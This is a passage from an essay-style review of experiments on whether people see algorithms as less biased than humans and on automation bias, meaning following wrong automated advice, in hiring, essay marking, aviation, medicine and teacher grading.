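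The belief also made participants more willing to endorse the stereotypes that fuel discrimination and less willing to act against potentially discriminatory outcomes. This resembles the manager's inference that a gap between two essay scores must come from the reader. If the process is fair, a gap between men and women must come from the men and women themselves.

In *Assumptions About Algorithms’ Capacity for Discrimination*, Jago and Laurin (2022) ran seven studies and found that participants assumed algorithms discriminate less than people because they thought algorithms were more accurate and less emotional. As a result, people who expected to face discrimination became more interested in having an algorithm evaluate them. That choice can be reasonable for someone with good reason to distrust the human evaluator, even if the algorithm is also flawed.

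*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, gives the most detailed figures. In most of its eight studies, participants read about AeonTech, a fictional technology company that hires almost no women. An external audit has traced the problem to the first stage of hiring, where either a human resources (HR) specialist or a self-learning algorithm rates each application from one to five stars and systematically gives women fewer stars. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with various statements.

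| What participants rated | Human screener | Algorithm | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screener discriminated (230 people) | 89 | 80 | 0.41 |
| The screener was objective (230 people) | 25 | 51 | 1.04 |
| Prejudice motivated the screener (230 people) | 72 | 54 | 0.69 |
| Anger, outrage and disgust at the discrimination (770 people) | 73 | 61 | 0.42 |
| The company is liable for intentional discrimination (225 men) | 67 | 49 | 0.61 |

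The last column gives Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the answers in each group roughly follow a bell curve, a d of 0.42 means that if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who read about the human would be more outraged about 62% of the time.

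The label affected participants' judgments, but it did not make them think the algorithm was neutral. Those who read about the algorithm still agreed strongly that it had discriminated, and they rated its objectivity only near the middle of the scale. The largest effect also came from a measure whose wording favours algorithms. One of its three statements was that the screener "is data-driven", which is literally true of a system that learns from data.

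The effect on outrage is less certain than it appears in the table. The first 240 participants showed no statistically clear difference, so the researchers registered a plan to recruit more and reached about 800. Five further studies all found less outrage at algorithms, with effect sizes from 0.26 to 0.80. The smallest effect came from the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population, and it is probably the best guide to how the public would react.

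Another of the studies measured anger at the company before and after participants learned of the discrimination. Participants started out angrier at a company that screened applicants by algorithm (24) than at one that used a person (11). After they learned of the discrimination, anger rose by 41 points to 65 for the company using an algorithm and by 49 points to 60 for the one using a person. The final difference could have been chance, so using an algorithm did not leave the company any better off. The same study asked whether men are statistically better at maths than women. Agreement averaged about 20 out of 100 whether participants had read about an algorithm or a person, so there was no sign on this one question of the stereotyping that Bonezzi and Ostinelli reported.

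When the screener favoured women and the company had become one of the best in its industry for gender equality, participants gave it less credit if an algorithm was responsible (42) than if a person was (51). They seem to react less strongly to anything an algorithm does, good or bad, rather than simply liking algorithms more.

### Bad news from a manager or a machine

Participants in those studies were onlookers. Choi and Chao ran six experiments, with 2,794 participants, on how people react to decisions about themselves. In the first, 177 students at an Asian university imagined being interns in a dispute with a colleague over who deserved a job offer and credit for a project. Either an HR manager with ten years' experience or an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data settled the dispute. The students then rated on a seven-point scale how fair, impartial and free of bias the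 decision-maker was.

In the first experiment, when participants won the dispute, they rated the manager and the AI system about equally. Losing lowered the manager's rating by 1.84 points and the system's by 0.89, which left the system 0.72 points ahead. In the second experiment, 421 American adults imagined a similar dispute over a bonus. After a loss, the manager's rating fell by 2.35 points and the system's by 1.51, leaving a gap of 0.53.

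These figures show that whether participants won or lost mattered more than who decided. Participants still thought less of an AI system that ruled against them, but they were less inclined to suspect it than to suspect a manager, even though they had read that it learned from past personnel data. The system could pick up any bias in the decisions recorded in that data.

The next two experiments concerned an employee who had caused a car accident while speeding to cover a colleague's shift. One had 248 American participants and the other had 638 people from elsewhere, mostly Europe and Africa. When the penalty was dismissal, people again thought the AI system was fairer, and those who thought the decision-maker was fairer were more willing to accept the decision and stay committed to the company. When the penalty was a three-month suspension or there was no penalty, the label did not reliably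 affect acceptance by changing how fair people thought the decision-maker was.

Another experiment gave participants a real but minor setback. It had 218 students do a practice round of a task that involved clicking on dots. Some believed that an AI system would assess their performance, and others believed that a research assistant would. All of them were then told that they had to do five more rounds, whatever their score. Students who believed that AI had made the decision rated it as fairer, and those who gave higher fairness ratings tended to score better in the final round.

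In the last experiment, the advantage shrank among participants who were reminded that AI can be biased. In a later summary for managers, Chao and Choi write that participants who had learned that algorithms often replicate human biases reacted to bad news the same way whether a person or an algorithm delivered it. Choi and Chao describe a similar result from Jago and Laurin, whose participants stopped preferring an algorithm once they learned that such systems train on past human judgements.

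Other evidence is less encouraging about this seemingly easy remedy. *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (2025), an experiment on hiring with 716 participants, found that explaining how algorithms learn from past human decisions had no effect on people's views. The results may differ because Choi and Chao's reminder stated the conclusion that AI can be biased, whereas an explanation of training leaves people to infer it. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

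People's opinion of AI can also shift depending on what they have just been thinking about. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a survey of 11,000 people in eight European countries. Respondents said how likely they thought AI systems and human recruiters were to discriminate against them in public-sector hiring. Half answered about AI first, and the other half answered about recruiters first. People viewed AI more favorably when they had just considered human recruiters, and viewed recruiters less favorably when they had just considered AI.

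No respondent had learned anything new about either. The political scientist Florian Stoeckel, one of the researchers, warns that advocates of AI may therefore win acceptance by emphasizing human failings rather than showing that a particular system is fair. The manager's comparison of reader and model might have a similar effect by drawing attention to readers' failings.

### Four reasons for expecting impartiality

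These studies give different explanations for why algorithms seem less biased. Each explanation is partly true of real models, but none justifies concluding that a model is impartial.

Choi and Chao trace the advantage in perceived fairness mainly to the belief that AI has no emotions, and Jago and Laurin's participants held a similar belief. A model has no moods or grudges, which removes one source of noise, but it may learn from people's impulsive behaviour. The Becker Friedman Institute, at the University of Chicago, describes research on two social-media algorithms, one that ranks posts in a news feed and one that suggests people to connect with. The rankings, which rely on users' more automatic behaviour, showed signs of bias against out-groups. The researchers found no detectable disparity in the suggestions, which rely on more deliberate choices. Neither algorithm has emotions, so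 a lack of emotion cannot explain the difference.

Bigman and colleagues argue that people get angry at a discriminating recruiter partly because they infer that the recruiter dislikes women, and that they are slower to infer this about software. In one experiment, 783 people read about a biased hiring algorithm or a biased HR specialist. Those told that the algorithm came from a company known for treating women badly were as outraged as those who read about the specialist, at about 5.8 on a seven-point scale. Outrage averaged 5.0 when the algorithm came from a company founded by women and known for equal pay, although it discriminated in the same way in both versions.

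Motive may not fully explain people's outrage, though. Describing the algorithm as humanlike, with tastes and opinions, raised participants' ratings of its prejudice from 46 to 60 but left their outrage unchanged at about 52.

People can reasonably consider motive when deciding whom to blame. The American law that participants read about in the liability study requires intent for this kind of claim, so they may have been right to hold the company less liable when an algorithm did the screening. But motive is weak evidence of whether a score is right. The essay model can consistently undervalue a kind of writing without any ill will, and a rejected applicant loses the same job whether a person or an algorithm did the screening.

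A third reason is that algorithms apply the same rules to everybody. Bonezzi and Ostinelli treat this as part of a single belief that algorithms ignore who they are judging, but a rule applied to everybody can still depend on who is being judged. Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool, on which Bigman and colleagues based their vignettes, marked down résumés that contained phrases such as "women's chess club captain" or the names of women's colleges. A program can apply that rule to every résumé, including men's, and nearly all the applicants who lose points will still be women.

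The same example casts doubt on the idea that an algorithm has no information about who it is judging. A model can respond to an applicant's sex even if the résumé doesn't state it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Algorithmic Bias* lists proxy variables (recorded facts that stand in for others), design decisions, and the way developers define their data among the ways discrimination enters a system. A whole application essay gives a language model many such proxies, including the writer's English, which affected marks in the open models described earlier.

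In *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, Sarial‐Abi (2026) analysed existing data and ran four experiments, and found that members of legally protected groups, such as racial minorities, responded more negatively to discriminatory algorithms when the algorithms seemed to sort people into social categories as humans do. This fits Bonezzi and Ostinelli's account, since an algorithm that visibly categorises people no longer seems blind to who they are.

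To the extent that an algorithm really does ignore context, that is as much a reason to doubt it as to trust it. Choi and Chao note that this trait can make AI seem fairer, because it looks consistent, or less fair, because it ignores individual circumstances. The model that gave every student a 30% risk of failing treated those with night jobs exactly like the rest, so it was wrong about all of them. If the manager trusts the model because it looks only at the essay, that same limit means the reader might have information that the model lacks.

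### Experiments that favour the human

Several experiments found that people rated algorithms no better than humans, or rated them worse. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed participants a series of loan applicants, each with an assessment of whether they would repay. Participants were told that the assessments came from either a statistical model or a human analyst, but the content was the same in both cases. Some participants saw assessments biased against women, and others saw unbiased ones.

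Participants rated the model's assessments as less accurate, less fair and harder to interpret than identical assessments from the analyst. The gap appeared after they saw a single mistake, and biased mistakes tended to widen it. They judged an unbiased model about as harshly as a biased analyst. On this evidence, a manager watching both would be more likely to suspect the model than the analyst.

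The conflict with the earlier studies may partly reflect two meanings of "fair". People can believe that an algorithm is impartial and still think that it should not make the decision. In *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*, most participants preferred a human to allocate resources, although they expected AI to be more impartial. Bigman and colleagues found a similar pattern in the study that measured anger twice. People thought it less acceptable for an algorithm to screen applicants than for an HR specialist to do so (57 against 73), but they also thought the algorithm less prejudiced (62 against 69).

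This cannot be the full explanation, because Mok and colleagues' participants also thought the model less accurate and reacted more strongly to its biased errors. Another difference is that the participants saw the mistakes case by case, while AeonTech's critics read a summary of an audit. Seeing errors may damage an algorithm's reputation more than reading about them. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a hiring experiment with a biased algorithm, participants who noticed the bias also rated algorithms as less fair, but they may have noticed it because they were already sceptical.

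Saying that an algorithm rather than a human made a decision sometimes makes no difference to how biased people think it is. In *Artificial fairness?*, more than 600 people judged a police decision. They thought it equally unbiased whether an algorithm or a human made it, but less biased when it turned out well. Choi and Chao's participants were also influenced more by the outcome than by the decision-maker.

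Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* describes nine experiments, with more than 6,000 participants, in which Carey Morewedge, Begüm Çeliktutan and Romain Cadario tested whether people see bias in their own choices. In the first, participants rated how likely they were to rent various Airbnb listings, each showing a star rating and a host's name that was either distinctively African American or distinctively white. The researchers then explained how a host's race can influence such ratings, showed participants a set of ratings, and asked how likely it was that bias had affected those ratings. Some participants knew the ratings were their own, while others saw their own ratings but believed that an algorithm or another participant had produced them.

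In *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, participants saw more bias in their own ratings when they thought an algorithm had made them, and were more willing to correct them. The participants most prone to the bias blind spot, the failure to see one's own biases as readily as other people's, were also the most likely to see more bias in the algorithm than in themselves.

The experiments also compared algorithms with other people, as the manager does, and participants saw about as much bias in each. So people seem to stop assuming that algorithms are neutral when researchers have just explained what bias to look for, much as they did after Choi and Chao's reminder. The results also suggest how a dispute over an essay could become hard to resolve. The reader knows the reasons for the 10 and will tend to see bias in the model. Without direct access to the reader's thinking or a reminder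 that models can be biased, the manager may think the reader is the biased one.

Labels can also lower people's opinion of AI writing. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Fiedler and Döpke on German academic theses, in which evaluators preferred texts with a human label to identical texts with an AI label, even when the label was false. In the paper's own trial, experts edited scientific abstracts written by people or by AI. Reviewers judged the edited versions blind and accepted both kinds at similar rates, which supports the idea that the label drives such preferences, rather than the quality of the text. But these studies concern AI as an author, and a person may think a model writes badly and still trust it to judge others without bias.

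Essay marking is closer to the manager's case. *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?*, a study of how pupils respond to decisions by teachers and by AI, cites research in which undergraduates lost confidence in their essay marks when they learned that the marks came from AI. They could not reliably tell who had marked their work. This counts against assuming that people see AI markers as neutral. But confidence in a mark depends both on whether students think the marker understood the essay and on whether they think it was biased.

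### Professionals and the person who disagrees

Most of these participants were students or people recruited online who read a short story and answered questions about it. They usually couldn't investigate beyond the facts in the story, so they had little to go on except their general beliefs about people and machines. An admissions manager can read the essay, check how the reader and the model have scored other essays, and ask the reader for an explanation. General beliefs may matter less to a manager who does this, but one with 50 more discrepancies to resolve that afternoon may rely on those beliefs just as much as the participants did.

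Professionals also see the same system's output repeatedly and may have to answer for a bad decision. A one-off vignette reproduces neither condition, and the loan experiment suggests that watching a system make mistakes can reverse the effect. The researchers also usually excluded anyone who could not recall whether a person or an algorithm had made the decision. This exclusion is sensible for testing the effect of a label, but the results may overstate the effect in a busy office where people barely notice who or what produced a score.

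Bigman and colleagues asked 155 employees at Norwegian financial technology companies, the closest to specialists in these experiments, to imagine gender discrimination in their own firm's hiring. These employees were also less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a man named Mr Davie did (6.2 against 6.6 on a seven-point scale). The gap was larger among those who said they knew more about AI, and absent among those who said they knew least. Expertise therefore may not stop people from judging algorithms more leniently, although the participants rated their own knowledge and none of them was making a real hiring decision.

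Chao and Choi tell managers that senior leaders are just as vulnerable as junior staff to assuming that AI is fair. That may well be true, but their experiments did not compare the two groups. Relocate Magazine's *Study finds fairness concerns in AI hiring are often reframed as risks* reports on research by Professor Elisabeth Kelan with 41 technology experts, HR professionals, AI companies and advisers. They often presented AI as a way to expose or reduce the biases in human hiring. They also acknowledged that algorithms can be biased, but tended to treat this as a legal, reputational or managerial risk and seldom as a reason to reject the technology. These discussions had no comparison group, so they show how people justify using AI but not whether it changes how they judge a colleague.

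None of these experiments measures whether an onlooker who sees a person disagree with a model concludes that the person is biased, which is the last step of the manager's reasoning. Bigman and colleagues measured anger at discrimination and judgements of the company responsible, and Choi and Chao measured opinions of whoever made the decision. The University of Exeter's survey comes closest, since thinking about AI made people more critical of human recruiters, but its questions were about recruiters in general and didn't describe anyone disagreeing with a model.

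In a simple, direct test, participants would see the scores of 10 and 7 given to one essay and rate how biased the reader who gave the 10 was. Half would learn that a second reader had given the 7, and half that a model had. If people treat the model as the baseline, the second group should rate the reader as more biased. Bonezzi and Ostinelli's results suggest that they would, whereas Mok and colleagues' results suggest that they would doubt the model instead. If participants could open the essay before answering, researchers could also count how many did.

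## Experiments on whether people follow wrong advice

Whatever the manager believes about algorithms, they still have to decide whether to keep the reader's 10 for the essay, adopt the model's 7, or open the file and check. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have studied choices like this by giving people an automated aid that sometimes fails, along with evidence that would show when it is wrong, and counting how often people follow the wrong advice anyway.

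### Wrong advice in the cockpit

In the standard example of a commission error, pilots in a flight simulator shut down the wrong engine. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, compared crews using electronic checklists with crews using a paper one. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of pilots followed an automated checklist's wrong advice, while 25% made the same error with a traditional checklist. The automation therefore accounts for about 50 of the 75 percentage points.

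Mosier, Palmer and Degani thought the problem extended beyond computers. They warned that asking crews to work from memory would also discourage them from gathering information, much as a checklist does when crews rely on it instead of the instruments to determine the aircraft's state.

The psychologist Linda Skitka built a simpler task that students could learn in an afternoon. As Skitka reports in *Automation*, written for NASA, 80 undergraduates tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Skitka told this group that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

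Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. These commission errors have no comparison group, since students without the aid received no instructions.

Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for those who worked alone. But they did much worse on the events where the aid failed, and a supervisor who looked only at the totals would not have noticed this new kind of error.

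### Saving effort or trusting the machine

Researchers have two main explanations for these errors. The first is that people save mental effort by using the machine's output instead of examining the evidence themselves. The second is that people overtrust the machine, meaning that they rely on it more than its performance warrants, often because they think its judgement is better than their own. The first explanation does not involve that belief. A manager might adopt the model's 7 simply because reading the essay takes ten minutes, without any view on whether the model is impartial. Persuading that manager that models can be biased would not necessarily lead them to read the essay.

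The two explanations, saving effort and overtrust, partly match the weak and strong forms of automation bias. Saving effort explains well why people in the weak form never look at the contrary evidence, but it has trouble explaining the strong form, in which people have already made the effort to examine that evidence. Overtrust can produce both forms, since a person who thinks a system is infallible has no reason to check it. When someone doesn't look at the evidence, we therefore can't tell from that alone whether they were saving effort or trusted the system too much.

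Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the two forms are also different moral failures. A doctor who could easily have checked and didn't has been negligent. One who saw the contrary evidence and deferred has given up the judgement that a human was there to provide. That doctor can justify the decision only by saying that the system is usually right, and can't give a reason based on the patient.

Several of Skitka's results favour the effort explanation. Her students followed the aid too often even though they underrated it, putting its reliability at about 81% when it was 94%. She then ran studies that removed the need to search for evidence. In one, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated a fire in the other. Skitka told them how often each source was right and asked which engine they would shut down. The average was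 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). Students generally chose whichever source was more reliable. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant also produced averages close to zero.

Skitka concluded that people follow wrong instructions mostly because they fail to check, not because they check and then dismiss what they find. That conclusion may be too strong, because the students were given an exact reliability figure for each source. The figures told them which source to trust, and overtrust means misjudging that. In the simulator study, students who followed more wrong instructions also agreed more strongly that the aid had made them more accurate (a correlation of 0.59) and that it had let them offload responsibility (0.66). The first correlation fits overtrust and the second fits saving effort. However, students answered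 these questions after the task, so their answers may partly be attempts to explain what they had done.

The car and nuclear scenarios also suggested a third influence, a preference for action. When either the computer or the gauges indicated a need to act and the other implied that nothing was wrong, students tended to favour action. In the simulator, the aid's wrong instructions were always to act, and the gauges usually implied that no action was needed. This preference may therefore explain some of the apparent deference to the aid.

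In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An aid diagnosed each fault, and students could verify the diagnosis by clicking to reveal the relevant readings. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a student accepted or rejected that diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the student had seen.

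Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened every one but could not report them correctly. Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when the flow was much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed it.

The strong form was therefore rare in this experiment. The four students who looked without taking anything in fit neither category neatly, because they consulted the evidence but did not notice the conflict. Similarly, a manager who already knows that the model gave an essay a 7 might read every page, miss anything that conflicts with that score, and remember the essay as deserving a 7.

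An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, gives better evidence of overtrust. Participants studied another player's record, judged whether that player would cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same encouragement from a human expert had no significant effect. A wish to save effort cannot easily explain this difference, because all of these participants had already formed a judgement and following either adviser took the same effort.

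Jovchevski and colleagues argue that deferring to an AI system can be biased even when the person is unsure and the system has a good record. Their example responds to the objection that people who change their minds may simply lack confidence, and that it is reasonable for an unsure person to defer to such a system. A loan officer thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income will repay, but an AI system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the system learned from data containing too few gig workers, but defers to it because it has usually been right. If the rating proves wrong, they argue, the officer's decision was biased, however unsure the officer felt.

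The example is convincing because the officer knows of a specific weakness in the system that applies to this applicant. It does not show that everyone who abandons a correct judgement is biased. Someone who knows of no such weakness, but knows that the system is usually more accurate than they are, may do well to defer, even though they will sometimes give up a right answer for a wrong one.

### Why agreement does not show automation bias

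This problem affects how to read a pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues present as a close match for strong automation bias. The researchers asked 28 trained experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, an expert adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their independent assessment. The switch made the estimate worse in 38 cases, about 7% of all assisted estimates, and better in 29.

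Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 switches that introduced errors as automation bias, but the experts did not know in advance which switches would help. If the images gave them no way to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, the same policy of sometimes deferring produced both the 38 errors and the 29 corrections. That policy did slightly more harm than good, though a gap of nine cases could easily be chance. To show bias, the researchers would need evidence that the experts could have recognised the wrong recommendations, for example because other experts reliably did so from the same images.

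Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which also tested pathology experts, found that they relied on the AI more under time pressure and that more experienced professionals relied on it less.

A simple agreement rate is even less informative. Suppose a model sorts 100 essays into passes and fails and gets 90 right. A reader who judged every essay correctly would agree with it on 90. So would a careless reader who read none of the essays and reversed ten of the model's decisions at random to appear diligent, but that reader would get only about 82 right. A third reader, who gets 85 right without seeing the model's decisions and whose errors are unrelated to the model's, would agree with it on about 78 even though it had no influence on them.

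To detect automation bias, researchers need to know how people decide when the system is wrong and how the same or similar people would have decided without it. They also need to show that people had access to contrary evidence. An experiment on electronic prescribing by Lyell and colleagues, also described by Jovchevski and colleagues, meets most of these requirements. It gave 120 final-year medical students simulated prescribing tasks. In the simpler tasks, wrong advice increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%, compared with no decision support. One reason was that students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistakes, which makes this the weak form of automation bias.

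People also follow wrong advice from other people, so even that comparison does not show that they defer to machines in particular. To test for that, an experiment has to give everyone the same wrong advice and change only whether they are told it came from a person or a machine.

### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran such a test with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's answers to an exercise, a list saying which of the five answer elements were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, and was asked what mark the work deserved. Some teachers saw work with four correct elements, which deserved an 8, and the others saw work with only one, which deserved a 2, so the proposed mark was either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers randomly varied whether it seemed to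 come from a colleague or from an AI grader.

| Proposed mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average distance from the fair mark: colleague's label | Average distance from the fair mark: AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the proposed mark was too harsh (a 5), teachers' own marks were about 22% further from the fair mark if the proposal was labeled as coming from an AI. That estimate adjusts for teachers' characteristics; the unadjusted difference is about 14%. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the interval for that estimate is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

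Most of the error did not depend on the label. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark were still 1.4 points from the fair mark on average. Accepting the 5 would have left them 3 points away. The AI label added about 0.3 points to the error. Testing only the AI label would have made deference to machines look much larger than it was.

This experiment is the closest to the manager's situation. If the essay deserves a 10, the model's 7 is an unduly harsh mark from a machine, the kind the Greek teachers were slower to correct. The teachers also had a list that made the fair mark easy to work out, which essay markers don't have. Goulas and colleagues point out that ambiguity and fatigue might make people rely on the AI more or judge more independently.

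It is less clear why harshness matters. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take a strict mark as a sign of competence, and based on a statistical analysis, they attribute much of the effect to how able and responsible the AI seemed. Yet teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both scenarios, although the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. That makes it hard to see how the AI could have gained influence by seeming more able. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so the choice may have affected the ratings.

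The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that familiarity with technology makes people better at catching its mistakes.

Other researchers have not found extra deference to algorithms. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants in total. In all three, when other information gave reason for doubt, people did not follow an algorithm's prediction significantly more than an equivalent prediction from a human expert. The last experiment involved 1,345 civil servants, so the result does not come only from members of the public playing an unfamiliar role.

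Alon-Barkat and Busuioc define automation bias partly by this comparison with a human adviser. Under the definition Jovchevski and colleagues use, people who follow an algorithm's wrong advice despite contrary evidence show automation bias even if they would follow a human just as readily. The Dutch results are therefore evidence against the idea that people defer more to algorithms than to human advisers, but they don't show that people are good at rejecting an algorithm's errors.

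The second Dutch experiment, with 904 participants, also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about a group. Participants did this to a similar extent with both kinds of adviser. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show selective adherence. They took part shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, but the experiment could not test this because every participant had lived through the scandal.

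Selective adherence is hard to detect from an override rate. Suppose a manager accepts the model's low marks for applicants from one school but overrules equally low marks for everyone else. The manager would seem to be using independent judgement, and an audit of the model alone might find nothing wrong, because the unfairness would come from the manager's choice of which marks to accept.

### Doctors who rely on AI too much and too little

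Some of the largest effects of wrong advice come from medicine. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

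| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of these cases right. Correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the middle column, so the drop does not show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have alone. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison. Experience does not always help, either. A later study by Mosier and colleagues, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

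Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice an AI system getting worse. They asked 48 participants in Germany, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation. Its actual accuracy was 90% in the first block of ten sounds, then 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the visual display from a different recording, as a further sign of malfunction.

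Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer, and their initial accuracy did not fall significantly. So the decline in that group's final accuracy came largely from the advice rather than from harder cases or tiredness.

The same participants also relied on the AI too little. In the first block, they would have been right 90% of the time if they had accepted every AI answer, but they were right only 81% of the time. In the last block, every AI answer was wrong, and they rejected most of them but still accepted some. Neither deference nor aversion to algorithms is enough to describe how these doctors behaved.

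Their early trust was reasonable, given the 96% figure, but most failed to revise it as disagreements accumulated. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 reported noticing this when the researchers asked directly about changes. In the group that answered first, participants' initial confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI, although their own accuracy had held up. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants questioned their own judgement instead of the system's. If so, people who disagree with a model may themselves treat its answer as the standard and assume the error is theirs.

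In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. Contextual information about patients improved their performance on average, but the AI predictions did not. The radiologists also treated their own information and the AI's prediction as statistically independent. If a radiologist and a model judge the same X-ray, the same shadow may mislead both, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two separate pieces of evidence would be.

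Some of the difference between these results may come from how the researchers chose the cases. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately supplied wrong suggestions, which gave radiologists many opportunities to defer when they shouldn't. When a system is usually right, most opportunities for error come from ignoring correct advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI support made accurate decisions much more likely, while wrong support lowered accuracy below its unaided level.

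### Attempts to reduce reliance on wrong advice

The heart-sound experiment also tested cognitive forcing, which makes people commit to their own judgement before they see the system's advice. The researchers expected it to help, but overall it did not. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer from the start. With only 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence of harm, but there is no sign of a benefit. Rosbach's pathologists also formed their own judgements first, and they still abandoned some correct estimates.

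Cognitive forcing is useful even if it doesn't change the final decision, because it records what people thought before they saw the advice. An organisation can then compare those initial answers with the system's answers and the final ones. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight could count as successful if the combined result beats the AI alone, or if it is no worse than the person alone. In their study, participants missed the first standard when the system worked well and the second when it failed. The second standard could be checked only because participants' initial judgements had been recorded.

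Jovchevski and colleagues cite research by Vered and colleagues in which explanations did not consistently stop people from accepting wrong suggestions and sometimes made them more accepting. In an older experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, participants learned that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had, but they trusted it more after being told why it might err. Perhaps an error seems less alarming once people understand it. An explanation is more likely to help if it lets a person check the answer, as when a model points to the paragraph for which it deducted marks.

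Holding people accountable has had mixed results. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that it reduced both omission and commission errors when participants had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when they had to answer only for how well they tracked the target. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers imposed accountability on professional pilots, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to work carefully.

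Accountability can also push people to follow a model's advice. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools were especially reliable but preferred to use them because it reduced their personal and professional risk. An admissions manager who must justify every disagreement with the model, but never an agreement, has a similar incentive. From outside, this agreement looks like automation bias, but the manager may not trust the model at all.

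Skitka's second simulator experiment tested several other remedies on 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. Working in pairs did not change the number of errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions or telling students during training that they must check every instruction. But students who were taught about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. They still missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce, perhaps because they had nothing definite to check when the aid gave no instruction.

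Seeing a system fail may protect people from following wrong advice better than being told that it can fail. In the space-capsule experiment, Manzey and colleagues had the aid give half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid gave another wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 students followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. Among students who worked the longest sessions, those who had seen an early failure checked 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for those who had not. The early failure sharply reduced students' trust, which recovered slowly as the aid gave correct diagnoses.

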